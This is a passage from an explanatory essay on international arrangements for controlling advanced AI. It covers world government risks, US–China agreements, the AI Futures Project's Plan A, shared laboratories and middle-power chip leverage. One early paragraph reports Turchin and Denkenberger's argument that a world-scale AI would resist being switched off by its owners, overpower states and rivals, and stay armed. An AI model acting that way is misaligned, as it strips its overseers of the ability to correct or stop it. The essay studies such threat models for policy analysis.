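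A world government could also make an honest mistake that nobody outside it could correct. Bostrom observes that when a state adopts ruinous policies today, its people can emigrate, its competitors can overtake it, and reformers can point to countries that do better. Suppose each of the five fallible states has an independent 10 percent chance of adopting a disastrous economic policy. The chance that all five adopt it, leaving no better example anywhere, is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. With a single government the chance is one in ten. Unification is therefore safer when one mistake anywhere would be fatal, as with an AI that escapes control, and more dangerous when one state's success could rescue the others. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within itself, but a bad one would have no reason to.

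The ruler might also be an AI. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that any AI whose goals extend to the whole Earth would need military power, even if it meant well. For instance, to protect everyone from other AIs, it would have to be able to act everywhere. Its owners might switch it off, states might resist it, and other developers might build a rival, so it would look for ways to defeat them, perhaps by hacking rather than with conventional weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger think it might stay armed even after winning, in case a new rival appeared.

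They also question the common assumption that the first superintelligence would win easily. An early AI might be only slightly stronger than a modern state, so the struggle could be violent, and a second AI might appear before it ended. They imagine 1,000 teams, each succeeding at a random time within one year, so that the second follows the first within hours. But they concede that few real teams are working on general AI. With five teams, the average gap would be about two months. The first AI might be unbeatable by then if it improved itself quickly, but might face a war if it improved slowly.

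The argument does not apply to every AI. A system that had limited goals or accepted correction from people would not need to defeat its owners. But the argument does count against the hope that a benevolent superintelligence would unify the world without violence, unless governments gave it power willingly.

### Arrangements short of unification

Restraining dangerous AI requires much less than a world state. Only the countries able to build it must stop, while the others must not help anyone evade the rules. In late 2026 the countries that must agree are the United States and China. If, for illustration, each country has an 80 percent chance of joining and decides independently, the chance that both join is 64 percent. For five countries the chance is 33 percent, and for 20 it is about 1 percent. As dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, more countries will have to agree, which is another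 reason delay makes control harder.

| Arrangement | How many states must agree | Who enforces it | Could it exist within a few years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement that others must follow | Two, with help from the main chip-making countries | Both governments, through chip supplies, sanctions and ultimately force | Yes, if both wanted it, which neither does |
| Plan A | Two at first, then every country with a major AI programme or a part in the chip supply | Each government at home, with rival auditors on site | Perhaps by 2029, if preparations start soon |
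| Shared international laboratory | A few to found it, but every capable state to give it a monopoly | Its governing council inside, member states outside | A small laboratory could, a monopoly probably not |
| Coalition of middle powers | A handful that control chip equipment, or a few dozen large markets | Members, by refusing to sell chip equipment or buy AI services | Yes, but it could only slow the leaders |

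An agreement that the United States and China made and imposed on everyone else would need the fewest signatures. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would work roughly this way, through a coalition led by the two countries. The rest of the world buys its best chips through supply chains that the two powers and their partners control, so they could cut off countries that didn't comply. They would find it harder to stop researchers from moving to a country outside the agreement. Other governments would also resent rules they had no part in making, as many resent the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers. The arrangement might feel like a world state to a small country, but it would concentrate less power than one because neither leader could give the other orders.

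### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A gives the most detailed account of how such an agreement could develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others wrote it as a story about the years to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040*, the project's announcement of the plan, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary, they reach their agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

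*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how two governments that expect each other to cheat could cooperate. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move nearly all of the existing ones into data centres that both could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Each government would still regulate its own companies, and both would raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth, but would have little say.

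Companies would have to reveal how they train their models. That would let outside researchers look for dangers, and it would help other companies catch up, so no single firm or country would get far ahead. Developers would keep the model weights private, because a secret project could otherwise start with the most advanced models.

Plan A relies on making each country's new data centres vulnerable to its rival, rather than on a world police force. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, quotes the scenario's scheme for "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". After the agreement, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its new ones in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each country could quickly seize the data centres near its own territory, so the owner would destroy them first. Neither side could then use the computing power it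 had gained during the agreement to race faster than before.

Congress and the companies that would pay for the buildings seem very unlikely to agree to put America's best computers where China could capture them. If the scheme failed, the race would resume with far more computing power than the world has now. Larsen thinks building that much is wise only if secret projects are a serious worry and the monitoring and destruction work reliably. The alternative is to stop improving AI altogether until the world is ready. The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for that option but fears the agreement would collapse within about a decade. Plan A's own pause would have to last five years, whereas in Gan's main example a voluntary pause stops being worthwhile after less than two.

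Plan A assumes political will without explaining where it would come from. As Astral Codex Ten acknowledges, the scenario gives the United States a wise president and has every other country behave realistically. There is a fairly good case that China would cooperate, since a country that is behind gains from an enforced tie. American cooperation depends on the country's leaders understanding the danger, and a vivid scenario may not persuade them. According to Axios, Vice President Vance read the group's earlier *AI 2027*, yet in 2026 he called the AI companies' request for regulation a Trojan horse. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A at only 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks that even under such a plan the chance of catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent.

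In the scenario, the agreement eventually leads to something close to a singleton. Around 2040, once researchers are certain that AI systems share human values, governments give the systems final control over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power. People still decide ordinary policy, but an AI can refuse an order to launch missiles or support a coup. This avoids the kind of violent takeover Turchin and Denkenberger describe, because governments hand over power by consent. But the handover would be very hard to reverse if the researchers turned out to be wrong about the systems' values.

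### Shared laboratories and middle powers

Some researchers would replace the competing AI projects with one that many countries run together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. American and Chinese scientists in a shared laboratory could see each other's work there, so few inspectors would be needed to monitor it. But governments would still have to check that nobody was running a secret project elsewhere, and a member that copied the laboratory's models could leave and start a competing project with the most advanced AI. The laboratory's governing council would also hold enormous power if the project succeeded.

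International laboratories usually take years to set up. European governments signed the convention for CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1953, less than four years after the first formal proposal, and its first accelerator started operating in 1957. Reagan and Gorbachev backed an international fusion reactor in 1985, but the partners did not sign the final agreement until 2006 and are still building it. An AI laboratory could start faster by renting existing data centres. But unless outside projects were banned, it would be one more competitor, and the Chinese government would see a laboratory that only American allies could join as an American project.

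Middle powers could act without waiting for the United States and China. Their market ban would take customers away from the leading companies, but their hold on the chip supply is more powerful. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make machines, parts or chips that those companies cannot quickly replace, and if they acted together they could slow the growth of computing in both countries. They could do little about chips that companies already own. They would also take a great risk, because most of them depend on American protection and the Dutch machines contain American parts. So far the Netherlands has used its position to support American policy by restricting sales to China.

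Recent diplomacy shows that countries can create new AI institutions quickly but cannot make the leading AI powers accept limits. In 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, agreed to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, only a year after China proposed it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The United States did not join. In February, officials from 85 countries met in Spain to discuss military AI. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that neither the United States nor China would sign a non-binding declaration that covered human oversight of AI weapons.
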